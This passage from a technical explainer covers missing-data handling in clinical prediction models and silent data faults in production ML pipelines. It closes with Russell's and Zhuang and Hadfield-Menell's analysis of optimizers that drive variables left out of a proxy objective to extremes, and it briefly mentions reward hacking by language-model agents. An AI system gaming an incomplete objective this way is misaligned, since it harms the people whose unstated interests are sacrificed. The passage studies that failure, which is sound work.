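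Imputation usually means estimating the missing value from the other inputs, as 0.8·*X*₁ does. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Dutch hospital used imputation with a model that predicted nausea after surgery. The software calculated the risk during the operation, when the doctor could not ask the anaesthetised patient about smoking or past nausea. One input, whether the surgery was of a high-risk type, was often missing because staff had recorded the procedure only as free text. The software estimated this input from the department doing the operation. Kappen and colleagues recommend this over dropping the input or filling in its overall mean.

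Imputation fails if the other inputs carry no information about the missing one. If the correlation in the example were 0 instead of 0.8, the estimate would just be the mean. Imputation can also fail with the best possible estimate if the outcome is a curved function of the missing input. If *Y* = *X*₂² in the example, squaring the estimate gives (0.8·*X*₁)², but the true average of *X*₂² is (0.8·*X*₁)² + 0.36, because patients vary around the estimate and deviations above and below it don't cancel once squared. Le Morvan and colleagues show that the shortfall depends on the curvature of the outcome and on how uncertain the missing value remains, so it is small when either is small.

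One remedy is multiple imputation, which draws many plausible values for the blank, makes a prediction from each and averages the predictions. In the curved example, the average is correct. Josse and colleagues showed that a model built for complete data can predict optimally this way if the draws come from the correct distribution. Le Morvan and colleagues instead trained one neural network to impute and predict together, so that each step could adapt to the other. On simulated data, this did better than the two-step methods they compared it with.

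### Using the pattern as an input

Filling in a missing value removes the information that it was missing. A missing-value indicator preserves that information by adding a column that is 1 when the input is absent and 0 when it is present. Van Ness and colleagues worked out the indicator's effect in a linear model with a single input, where the mean replaces missing values. For patients without the value, the model predicts the average outcome of the training patients who also lacked it. If doctors skip a test when a patient looks well, those patients tend to do well, and the model learns this even though nobody recorded how they looked.

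An indicator in a linear model can move a prediction up or down, but it doesn't change the weights on the other inputs. In the blood-test example, where blanks are accidental, the indicator gets a weight of zero and the model stays at 1.59·*X*₁. Indicators can also double the number of inputs. Van Ness and colleagues found that in datasets with many inputs, many uninformative indicators can cause overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. They suggest keeping only the indicators that are statistically associated with the outcome.

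A decision tree can branch on whether a value is missing. A tree predicts through a series of tests, such as whether creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is above a threshold. A method called "missing incorporated in attribute" adds missingness to these tests. At each split, the training algorithm tries sending patients with a missing value down the low branch, sending them down the high branch, and separating them from all patients with measured values, and it keeps whichever option predicts best. Josse and colleagues recommend the method because it works with both informative and uninformative missingness, without imputation. However, a single tree can only approximate a line such as 1.8·*X*₁ in steps, and every extra step leaves fewer patients to learn the next one from.

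The most literal way to handle the 2^*d* functions is to fit a separate submodel for each pattern of missing values. In the example, the submodel for patients without *X*₂ learns 1.8·*X*₁ directly, and a patient with both results gets *X*₁ + *X*₂. However, each submodel trains only on the patients who share its pattern, and twenty-one laboratory tests have more than two million possible patterns. Far fewer occur in practice, but many of those will have only a handful of patients, and a pattern that first appears after training has no submodel. Stempfle and colleagues reduce the problem by giving all the submodels a common set of weights and correcting those weights for individual submodels only where the data justify it.

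### When the reasons for missing values change

Indicators, trees and submodels all learn what a missing value meant in the training data. They fail under missingness shift, when the inputs that are missing and the reasons they are missing change between training and use. The proof that almost any imputation works does not cover this case, because it assumes that the pattern of missing values keeps the same relation to the patient.

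Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, uses cholesterol to show the danger of a model learning from missing values. Family doctors tend not to test cholesterol in patients whose hearts they are not worried about, so in their records a missing result is a better sign than any result, even a low one. A model can therefore learn that "no test ordered" means "healthy". Groenwold cites a hospital study in which, for many common laboratory tests, the timing of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did. But once doctors learn that the model uses cholesterol, they may start ordering the test for more people, and a missing result then no longer means what it did in training, a problem Groenwold calls the curse of knowing.

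Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with two risk factors, one that doctors sometimes measured and one that nobody recorded. About a third of the patients had the bad outcome. The measurement was missing for about half of the patients, mostly those at lower risk on both factors. He trained several models on these patients and tested them on 20,000 new ones, varying doctors' habits in ordering the measurement. He scored the models by the c-statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

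| Ordering habits in use | Constant plus indicator | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Half measured, chosen by chance | 0.541 | 0.663 |

When testing habits stayed the same, the indicator model beat even a model with complete data, which scored 0.663, because a missing test gave it information about the unrecorded factor that the complete data did not contain. When the choice of whom to test became random, the indicator model did little better than chance.

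In the middle row, where everyone had the test, the indicator model ranked patients as well as the complete-data model did, but it overstated their risk by about 10 percentage points on average. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would miss this error. The model had learned what a given result meant from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, and those patients were sicker than average.

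The table's better results for multiple imputation are too optimistic, because the only variable available for estimating the missing measurement was the outcome, which nobody knows when making a prediction. The simulation is also, as Groenwold says, a single artificial case, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. He adds that how a model is presented may matter. Doctors can see from a printed score chart which tests count, but software that flags high-risk patients without showing this may not change their testing habits.

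Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, tested the cautious option of ignoring patterns in which tests staff order. They used real records from 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, and their models predicted survival from 21 kinds of laboratory test during the first 24 hours. Staff ordered fewer kinds of test at weekends for patients who went on to do well, so the pattern of missing values differed between weekdays and weekends. The team trained one version of each model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, kept the training groups the same size, and tested both on the same weekend patients. They call the gap between the two c-statistics the transfer loss, which measures how much worse a model predicts when ordering habits change after training.

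Ignoring the ordering pattern gave a transfer loss of 0.016. Adding indicators and the time since the last test reduced it to 0.011. A new model that also learned to predict which tests staff would order next, and when, scored 0.011 too. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the pattern hurts transfer and modelling it helps. The results weakly support this, but the standard deviations are around 0.01, larger than the differences between the methods, and another model that used indicators did worse than the one that ignored the pattern, at 0.020. A weekend is also a mild shift compared with a new hospital or a new testing policy. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that ignoring the pattern is automatically safe.

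### Choosing a method before training

So an engineer should decide before training how a model will handle missing values in use. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, studied the effects of using mismatched methods at different stages. They simulated 600 scenarios with 100,000 patients for training and 100,000 for validation, when developers check a finished model on new patients. One of the two inputs was missing in 10, 20 or 50 percent of cases, for reasons ranging from pure chance to dependence on both the missing value and the outcome. They tried combinations of the usual methods across training, validation and use: dropping incomplete records, filling in the mean, estimating from the other input, multiple imputation, and submodels.

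For a model that will run only when every input is present, training and validating on complete data or using multiple imputation that includes the outcome worked best. Developers can include the outcome during training and validation because they already know it. But no method estimated performance correctly if a value's absence depended on both the value itself and the outcome.

If the model will accept blanks, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend handling them the same way in development, validation and deployment. This result is partly true by definition, because they measured a validation's bias against the performance of the method used in deployment, but how often the mismatched combinations failed is informative. In one mismatch common in published work, developers validate a model with multiple imputation and then fill in means when doctors use it. The validation then estimates how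 well the model would perform if no data had been missing, rather than how well it performs with means filled in. QRISK, a widely used British model of cardiovascular risk, has a similar mismatch. Its developers trained it with multiple imputation for use on complete data, but in practice the software fills in average or most common values. The study suggests that such a model should ideally have two versions, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

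The team repeated the comparison on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, of whom 204 died within 90 days. A measure of lung function was missing for 1,208 of them. In these data, multiple imputation and a single estimate from the other inputs were nearly interchangeable, but other mismatches still gave quite large errors. The registry had already removed any variable with more than 20 percent of its values missing, which may have made the differences smaller than they would be elsewhere.

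A different approach is to train the model so that it seldom needs a missing value in the first place. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, define a model's missingness reliance, ρ, as the share of cases in which computing the prediction requires an absent input. Training then minimizes

average prediction error + α·ρ

where α sets how heavily to penalize that reliance. In their illustration, an ordinary decision tree for cognitive impairment begins with the volume of a brain region on an MRI scan, which 77 percent of patients have not had. The alternative tree begins with a short memory and reasoning test, and looks at the scan only for patients who score badly on it. Those patients have nearly always had one. Its c-statistic is 0.73 against 0.74 for the ordinary tree, and it never needs a missing value.

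Results on six real datasets varied. The figures here come from models that filled blanks with zero:

| Data and type of model | Ordinary: c-statistic, reliance | Avoiding: c-statistic, reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected dementia, random forest | 0.750, 66% | 0.780, 3% |
| Blood pressure, linear | 0.851, 100% | 0.845, 0.4% |
| Credit risk, boosted trees | 0.784, 69% | 0.756, 6% |

A random forest averages many trees, and in boosting each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The small losses in accuracy are partly a choice, because Stempfle and colleagues selected the model with the lowest reliance on missing values among those that reached at least 95 percent of the best c-statistic.

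The method depends on a pattern in which values are missing, such as when a clinic always orders a scan after a low test score. If values go missing purely by chance, the model can only avoid needing a missing input by using that input less. If the fact that a value is missing helps predict the outcome, a model with missingness indicators may predict better. The tests drew their training and test cases from the same data, so they do not show how well the models perform under missingness shift. For example, if the clinic no longer scanned every patient with a low score, the tree would again need values that were missing.

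### Declining to predict

All of these methods produce a prediction, however little information is left. A system can instead abstain, declining to answer and passing the case on, usually to a person. The standard rule, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters, is to decline when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from declining.

Let an error carry a loss of 1 and declining a loss of *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the system's preferred answer is right. The expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so the system should decline if 1 − *p* > *c*. Suppose a diagnostic system declines by sending the case to a specialist, with a loss of 0.20. It should then decline when *p* is below 0.80. When all inputs are present, *p* is 0.95 and the expected loss from answering is 0.05, so the system should answer. If a missing input lowers *p* to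 0.70, the expected loss from answering rises to 0.30, so the system should decline. Declining limits the increase in expected loss to 0.15 per case, instead of 0.25.

When some errors are worse than others, the system has to compare the expected loss from each answer with the loss from declining to answer. Suppose the loss is 5 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.20 for declining. If the system estimates a 10 percent chance of disease, the expected loss is 0.50 for answering "healthy" and 0.90 for answering "ill". Both exceed 0.20, so the system should decline, even though it estimates a 90 percent chance that the patient is healthy.

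Chow's rule works only if confidence falls when an input is missing, and filling in a value can prevent that. Suppose that, in the example of the two blood tests, a patient needs treatment if *X*₁ + *X*₂ is above 3. For a patient with *X*₁ = 2 and no *X*₂, software that fills in the mean, which is zero, gets a total of 2. If it treats that zero as a measurement, no uncertainty remains, so it advises against treatment with complete confidence and never triggers the rule. But if the result went missing by accident, about 84 percent of such patients need treatment.

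Multiple imputation handles this better because about 84 percent of the values it draws will put the total above 3, which gives a confidence of 0.84, just enough to recommend treatment. For a patient with *X*₁ = 1.8, the confidence would be about 0.66, and the system should decline. These figures hold only while the reasons for missing values stay the same. In Groenwold's simulation, the indicator model overstated risk by 10 points once everyone had the test, and an error that large can easily put a case on the wrong side of a threshold.

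Declining to predict can also become less practical. A specialist may have time to review a few incomplete cases a day, but if a laboratory fault blanks the same field for every patient, each case waits longer for review. Asking someone for the missing value may then take less work than handing over the whole case. Stempfle and colleagues suggest that a decision tree could instead stop at the first question whose answer is missing and give the best prediction available at that point, which is cruder but doesn't rely on a made-up value.

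## How missing data passes unnoticed through a production pipeline

The methods in the last section only work if the software knows which values are missing. A production pipeline is the chain of programs that collects a company's data, trains a model on it and delivers the model's predictions. In these pipelines, a missing value can look like an ordinary number. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens, using an example based on an outage at Google. The pipeline in the example trains a new model every day on recent records.

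1. An engineer makes a small change to the code that serves predictions. The change has a bug, and for some requests a call to another computer, which should supply one of the inputs, now fails and returns −1 as an error code.
2. The input is an integer and so is −1, so the model accepts it. It still makes predictions, but they are less accurate for the affected requests.
3. The pipeline logs the inputs, including every −1, and later adds the actual outcomes to make the next day's training data.
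4. The training code finds nothing wrong, because −1 is a valid value for the field, and the new model learns from the corrupted records.

Companies usually test a new model on held-out records before releasing it. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a study at Meta, that this test can miss a fault in the data because the held-out records probably contain it too. Repairing the fault can also make models less accurate. For example, if a new version of the Facebook app breaks the sound, the models retrain on faulty audio data, and their accuracy drops again once the sound is fixed.

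The blood-test example from the last section shows why. The outcome was *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂, the two tests had a correlation of 0.8, and a model with both results made no errors. Suppose the call that fetches *X*₂ now returns −1 for every patient.

| Stage | Model's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | *X*₁ + *X*₂ | 0 |
| The call starts to fail | *X*₁ − 1 | 2.00 |
| The model retrains on the −1s | 1.8·*X*₁ | 0.36 |
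| An engineer repairs the call | 1.8·*X*₁ + 0.5·*X*₂ + 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The model retrains on good data | *X*₁ + *X*₂ | 0 |

While *X*₂ is always −1, the data don't determine its weight, because a constant can cancel the effect of any weight. The table assumes that training starts from the old model and adjusts it gradually, which leaves a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.5. These cancel while *X*₂ is −1, but not when the true values return. The fall from 2.00 to 0.36 is also misleading, because on a dashboard it looks as if the problem has gone away, when the model has only learned to do without the input.

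### Faults that make inputs vanish

A failed call is only one way a pipeline can lose an input. The table applies the main ones to the hospital's dose program and gives a record that would expose each fault. Most of these records come from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | In the dose program | What would expose it |
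|---|---|---|
| Failed call | The laboratory's server does not answer, and the kidney result becomes −1 | A flag marking the value as missing before any code replaces it |
| Failed table join | Patient numbers change format, so no laboratory result matches its patient | A note of whether each match succeeded |
| Stale data | The nightly update fails, and the program uses last week's kidney result | The time of the last update |
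| Changed unit or type | One ward starts entering weight in pounds | The original entry, stored beside the converted value |
| Different code in training and use | The training code fills blanks with the average, and the live code fills them with zero | The same record, run through both programs |

A table join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared identifier, such as a patient number. When it fails, every input from the second table disappears at once. This is worse than losing the same inputs one at a time, because software that could estimate a missing kidney result from other blood tests can't do so if those are missing too.

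Stale data can be the hardest fault to detect by checking the values alone. Last week's kidney test result is a real measurement of the right patient, in the right unit and within the normal range. But if the patient's kidneys have failed since then, the program will calculate too high a dose.

Leest and colleagues also distinguish pipeline faults from real changes in the population, since both can produce the same numbers. Their example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the average number of songs played falls, subscribers may have lost interest, or a failed join may have filled some of their counts with zeros. If they have lost interest, more of them will leave, and the company may need to retrain its model. If the join failed, the subscribers have not changed, and the company needs to repair the join.

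### Checking each batch against a schema

The usual defence is data validation, which checks each batch of data before a model uses it. The check needs a schema, a written list of the expected inputs with their types, ranges and whether each is required. A short one for the dose program could look like this:

| Field | Required | Type | Range | Minimum share present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight_kg | yes | number | 35 to 250 | 99% |
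| age_years | yes | integer | 18 to 110 | 100% |
| kidney_ml_min | yes | integer | 5 to 150 | 90% |

The kidney field holds the volume of blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres a minute. "Required" means the column must exist in every batch, and the minimum share is the proportion of rows that must have a value in it. The schema allows one kidney result in ten to be blank because some results always arrive late.

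Validation then takes four steps:

1. Compute statistics for each field in the new batch, such as the share of values present, their type, and the smallest and largest value.
2. Compare each statistic with the schema.
3. If one of them breaks a rule, alert an engineer and keep the batch out of training, so that the previous model stays in use.
4. The engineer repairs the data if they are wrong, or updates the schema if the data are right and the schema is out of date.

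Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 records, 300 kidney results are −1 because calls to one laboratory failed, and another 40 are blank because they are late. One ward has also entered 120 weights in pounds.

The kidney column passes two checks, since 96 percent of its values are present and all are integers. But its smallest value is −1, below the minimum of 5, so the program raises an alert and holds the batch. The age column passes, and so does the weight column, whose values range from 41 to 214, even though 120 of them are more than twice what they should be.

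Only the range rule caught the failed calls. The batch would have passed if the schema had required only an integer, as in the Google example, or if the software had replaced each failed result with a typical value such as 90. In the second case, an engineer could still notice that an unusual number of patients had a result of exactly 90.

A range check can't catch weights recorded in pounds, because 165 is a believable weight in either unit, but comparing the batch with earlier ones can. If patients weigh 75 kilograms on average, the 120 wrong entries average about 165 and raise the batch's mean to about 86. A change that large in one day is suspicious in a big hospital, but it could easily be chance in a batch of only 20 patients.

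The fourth step also needs care, because an engineer tired of the alerts could lower the kidney minimum to −1, and the check would never report this bug again. If the hospital starts treating 16-year-olds, the new ages are correct, but changing the age range only stops the alert and doesn't make an adult dose formula safe for them. The schema still has no field for pregnancy, so the check cannot report that a patient's pregnancy status is missing.

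### Testing the training code with made-up data

A schema can also expose mistakes in the training code before any bad data arrive. Google's system generates random records that obey the schema and runs the training code on them. If the code crashes, it relies on something the schema does not guarantee.

For example, suppose the training code takes the logarithm of the kidney value, and the schema gives that field a type but no range. Some random records will contain zeros or negative numbers, which have no real logarithm, so the code fails. The engineer can then add the missing range to the schema or make the code handle such values. The random records will also include blanks, because the schema allows up to 10 percent of values to be missing, and code that cannot handle a blank fails too.

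This test finds errors that stop a program, but no program stopped during the outage. Code that accepts −1 and treats it as a measurement will pass the test. The test can still help indirectly, because it requires someone to write down the expected range, and checking real data against that range would have caught the −1.

### Google, Amazon and Meta

Zinkevich and colleagues reported that in 2019 hundreds of product teams at Google were using their system to check several petabytes (several million gigabytes) of data a day. They say it helped teams catch errors earlier, build better models and debug for less time. These are the developers' own claims, but few validation tools have had so much use.

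Engineers using Amazon's tool Deequ write their expectations about data as short tests, much as programmers write tests for code. In *Deequ*, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues give the example of predicting clicks on film trailers. One test requires each trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds. It catches a switch from seconds to milliseconds, as well as missing durations that a program has filled with 0, the default integer value in many programming languages. Other tests allow only genres that appeared in the training data and check that the mix of genres has not shifted too much. If a test fails, the pipeline stops and notifies the engineers. The paper describes how Deequ works but does not measure how many faults it catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

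Writing such tests takes a lot of work when a model has thousands of inputs, so Deequ can suggest tests from a profile of the data. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes how Deequ can also look for anomalies in the history of its quality measurements, so nobody has to choose an exact threshold.

Meta had tried schemas and hand-written rules like these before Shankar and colleagues began their study. Its engineers could not keep the rules up to date as the data changed and people left their teams. Meta had also encouraged them to set an alert for any input whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30 percent. The alerts produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method.

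Alerting on a fixed percentage drop works badly because inputs differ in how much they normally vary. If the kidney result is usually present for 96 percent of patients, give or take a point, then a fall to 70 percent is a serious fault, but it is a relative drop of only 27 percent and triggers no alert. An optional field that is usually present for 20 percent of patients, give or take 5 points, can fall to 13 percent on an ordinary day, and this relative drop of 35 percent does trigger an alert.

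A better measure divides the change by the field's usual variation:

*z* = (today's value − average of the last seven days) / standard deviation of the last seven days

For the kidney result, *z* is −26, and for the optional field it is −1.4.

Even this measure produces false alarms if a model has enough inputs. The Instagram models in the study had at least 20,000 each, and a statistical test that wrongly reports a change 5 percent of the time would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day across 20,000 inputs. Many inputs also measure nearly the same thing, such as whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so a single harmless change can set off several alerts at once.

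Meta's new system, GATE, deals with this by grouping inputs that tend to change together. Every day, it computes six statistics for each input, including the share of values present, the mean and how often the most common value occurs. It converts each statistic to a *z* score and averages the absolute values of those scores within each group. It then compares the day's averages with those of the most similar earlier days that had no known problem, and raises an alert if they differ too much. Averaging reduces the effect of a single unusual input in a large group, which makes faults that affect the whole group easier to detect.

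Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines. They counted a day as a failure if the model's predictions got worse by more than a set amount or if users' clicks fell sharply. Recall is the share of real failures that trigger an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Because the engineers needed to catch most failures, the researchers fixed recall at 90 percent and compared precision.

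| | First pipeline | Second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Days that were failures, depending on severity | 17 to 33% | 44 to 59% |
| GATE's precision relative to an earlier automatic method | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |

Precision cannot exceed 100 percent, so an average improvement of 2.9 times means that the earlier method's precision was 34 percent or less for at least one level of severity. At that level, about two-thirds or more of its alerts were false. The second pipeline had less room for improvement, because an alert every day would already have been right 44 to 59 percent of the time.

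The evidence is still limited because a month of data from the first pipeline contains only about 5 to 10 failures. One or two more false alarms could change the ratio considerably. In that pipeline, a simpler but much slower test that compares the whole distribution of each input matched GATE's precision at the strictest severity level. GATE's alerts were almost random in its first week because it had too few earlier days for comparison.

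Shankar and colleagues describe one case in which the grouping clearly helped. A model's performance had dropped, and nobody had found the cause after several days, partly because most of the model's more than 10,000 inputs had at least one abnormal statistic. Many inputs in GATE's most abnormal group had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

*Auto-Validate-by-History* (2023) also aims to replace hand-written rules. It derives its checks from the statistics of a pipeline's past runs and offers mathematical guarantees about the checks' precision. All such methods assume that the past runs were mostly sound. If a laboratory's results have been −1 for months, the system will treat −1 as normal.

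### Which faults are worth repairing

These systems date from 2018 to 2023, but according to Leest and colleagues, engineers still follow data-quality measurements on dashboards and take turns being on call to investigate alerts. Current tools for managing model inputs can record when an input was last updated or whether a join succeeded. But an alert based on those records does not show how much the fault affects the model. A large change in the data may hardly matter, while a short delay in one important input may do serious damage.

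Engineers could measure the damage directly if they knew the correct answers, but those often arrive late. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the current faults in older records whose outcomes they already know:

1. Take older records with known outcomes, from a time when the model worked well.
2. Introduce the fault seen in the current data. If age is now missing for 60 percent of users, remove it from the same share of the old records and fill the blanks as the pipeline does.
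3. Give more weight to old records that resemble current users, judging by inputs that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on these records and score it against the known outcomes, which gives an estimate of its current performance.
5. Undo one fault and run the model again. The difference estimates how much that repair would help.

The third step allows for real changes in the population. Leaving it out can cause serious problems, but so can relying on it alone. In a test with the music subscribers, reweighting alone estimated the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) with an average error of 0.01 when people's listening habits had really changed. When a failed join had caused a similar change in the data, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that performance had stayed the same. The reweighting had treated active listeners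 with missing counts as if they had lost interest.

Leest and colleagues then simulated six faults in real datasets: a missing field, a failed join, an out-of-date snapshot, a delay in processing recent events, a changed conversion and a partly completed software update. The table gives the average error in the model's estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data and type of fault | Assume no change | Reweight only | Reproduce fault and reweight |
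|---|---|---|---|
| Music subscribers, missing inputs | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 |
| Music subscribers, stale inputs | 12.58 | 4.96 | 3.82 |
| Loan defaults, missing inputs | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Twelve benchmark datasets, missing inputs | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 |

Most of the improvement for the subscribers and the loans came from the reweighting, because those populations had changed a great deal. Reweighting helped much less with a model that predicted how long trips would take. After simulated changes to conversions, reweighting alone reduced the error in that model's estimated performance by only 2 percent, while the full method reduced it by about 90 percent. For the F1 score of the loan model with missing inputs, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate than the full method.

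Accounting for changes in the population also improved the estimates of how much a repair would help. For subscribers with missing inputs, assuming that the repair would achieve nothing gave an average error of 2.35 points of accuracy. Reproducing the fault in the old population reduced the error to 1.55 points, and adding the reweighting reduced it to 0.87.

A twelve-week simulation of the subscription model shows how an engineer might use this method. In week 6, the join with users' profiles was failing for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed list of payment types was doing more damage, and the method correctly ranked it first. In week 12, updating an old snapshot of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons unrelated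 to the simulated faults.

The main experiments assume that the engineers have already identified every fault. When there were four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse with each one the engineers missed. The method is therefore useful for deciding what to repair first, but engineers need another way to find the faults, and nobody has yet tested the method on a working system with real incidents. The pipeline must also record that a value was missing before other code fills the blank, because engineers can't reproduce a failed call if its only trace is a −1 among other integers.

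### Ordinary causes of machine-learning outages

Most of the faults in this section could happen in any large software system. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, drew on almost 15 years of experience at Google to review the outages of one of its largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They found that most had more to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, which runs across many computers, than with machine learning.

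The counts come from secondhand summaries of the review. *Machine Learning Systems Design*, a Stanford course (Huyen, 2022), attributes 60 of the 96 failures, or about 63 percent, to causes not specific to machine learning. That leaves 36 failures, or 38 percent, for machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by a Google engineer (McGlohon, 2021), gives 30 percent as inherent to machine learning and 40 percent as inherent to distributed systems, so the two summaries probably classify failures differently. Both support the review's main finding, though McGlohon's 40 percent is not a majority.

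Missing data still matters, even when the cause is an ordinary distributed-systems fault such as a failed call between two computers or a delayed update. In most software, such a fault causes an error message or a blank page, but a model can turn it into a plausible prediction and then learn from it. *Reliable Machine Learning*, an O'Reilly book that Underwood co-wrote, lists a lack of data and a lack of correctly formatted data among the most common failures of training pipelines.

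The review may also undercount silent failures. McGlohon describes it as an analysis of postmortems, the reports engineers write after an incident, and engineers can't write one about a fault they haven't noticed. A −1 that makes predictions slightly worse for a few users is less likely to lead to a report than an outage that stops the whole pipeline.

McGlohon's talk recommends mostly ordinary engineering practices. Teams should make failures obvious, test changes to data as well as code, tell data owners when and where the model needs their data, use fewer data sources, and make it easy to return to an earlier version. After a fault like the one at Google, engineers have to return to the earlier model and also remove the corrupted records from the training data so that the next model doesn't learn from them again.

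## What an optimizer does with a variable its objective leaves out

The models in the preceding sections made predictions. When one lacked a variable, such as the pneumonia patients' intensive care, its estimate was wrong, but the estimate alone changed nothing. An optimizer searches for the plan that scores highest on an objective, and carrying out that plan can change variables the objective omits.

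The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Suppose a clinic sets a scheduling program to maximize the number of patients a doctor sees in a 480-minute day. With 20-minute appointments, the doctor sees 24. The objective does not include appointment length, so the program can shorten appointments without lowering its score and use the minutes saved to fit in more patients. It therefore sets every appointment to the shortest length the booking system allows. If that is 5 minutes, the doctor sees 96 patients and examines few of them properly. The objective also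 omits the colour of the waiting room, but the program does not change it because repainting frees no minutes.

A designer usually gives an optimizer a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything the designer cares about. Similarly, a prompt to a language-model agent conveys only part of what the user intends, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out.

### Why ignored variables fall to their minimum

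*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's observation into a mathematical model. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a state *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L) gives the amount of each. The person's utility, *U*(*s*), rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of the resource. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound, *b*_i. The person gives the optimizer a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and rises with each of them.

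Theorem 1 states that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the optimizer settles on a state in which some ignored attribute is above its lower bound.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy stays the same because it does not depend on this attribute, but some of the resource is now free.
3. Use the freed resource to raise a counted attribute slightly. The new state is possible, and its proxy value is higher.
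4. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy value, so the optimizer would not have settled there.

The theorem does not imply that the final state is bad. If the clinic's booking system allowed no appointment shorter than 15 minutes, the program would cut every appointment to 15 minutes, and that might serve the patients well.

### A recommender system with four attributes

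Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values may total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

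For illustration, let every lower bound be 0 and let the system start at (1, 1, 7, 7), with low revenue and quality but high diversity and well-being. The squares total 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, so the system can raise revenue and quality only by lowering the other two. If it treats the two counted attributes alike, and the two ignored ones alike, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
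|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the optimizer raises total utility. Resource use grows with the square of each attribute, so each further unit takes more resources than the last, and a small cut in diversity at the start allows a revenue gain about seven times as large. Once all four attributes reach 5, the gain only equals the loss, and after that each cut loses more utility than it adds. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers total utility by almost 2.

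The proxy rises throughout, so someone who watched only revenue and quality would have no sign that the total had peaked at 20.

### When the loss has no limit

The loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact (here, closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable. Then for any incomplete proxy of the kind described, any attribute it ignores, and any *u*, however low, there is a threshold *B*. If the attribute's lower bound is below *B*, pursuing the proxy to its limit reduces utility to *u* or lower.

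To see why, call a state acceptable if its utility is at least *u*. When the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. But if the ignored attribute can go low enough, the optimizer can exceed that value by lowering the attribute further and spending the freed resource on a counted one. An optimizer that pursues the proxy to its limit will therefore end up among the unacceptable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some *u*, there is a proxy that an optimizer can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to *u* or above.

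Setting lower bounds below 0 would not deepen the loss in the recommender example, because the square of a negative number is positive. Lowering well-being to −3 would use 9 units of the budget instead of freeing any. The model assumes that *C* rises with every attribute, and the squares break that assumption for negative values.

A small change to the example satisfies the assumption. Suppose each positive value still uses an amount of the budget equal to its square, but each unit below 0 adds one unit to the budget, as if the site could earn money by harming its users. With lower bounds of −50, the optimizer ends at (10, 10, −50, −50), and total utility is −80. With lower bounds of −350, it ends at (20, 20, −350, −350), and the total is −660. Lowering the bounds further increases the loss, while revenue and quality grow more and more slowly.

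### When an incomplete objective does no harm

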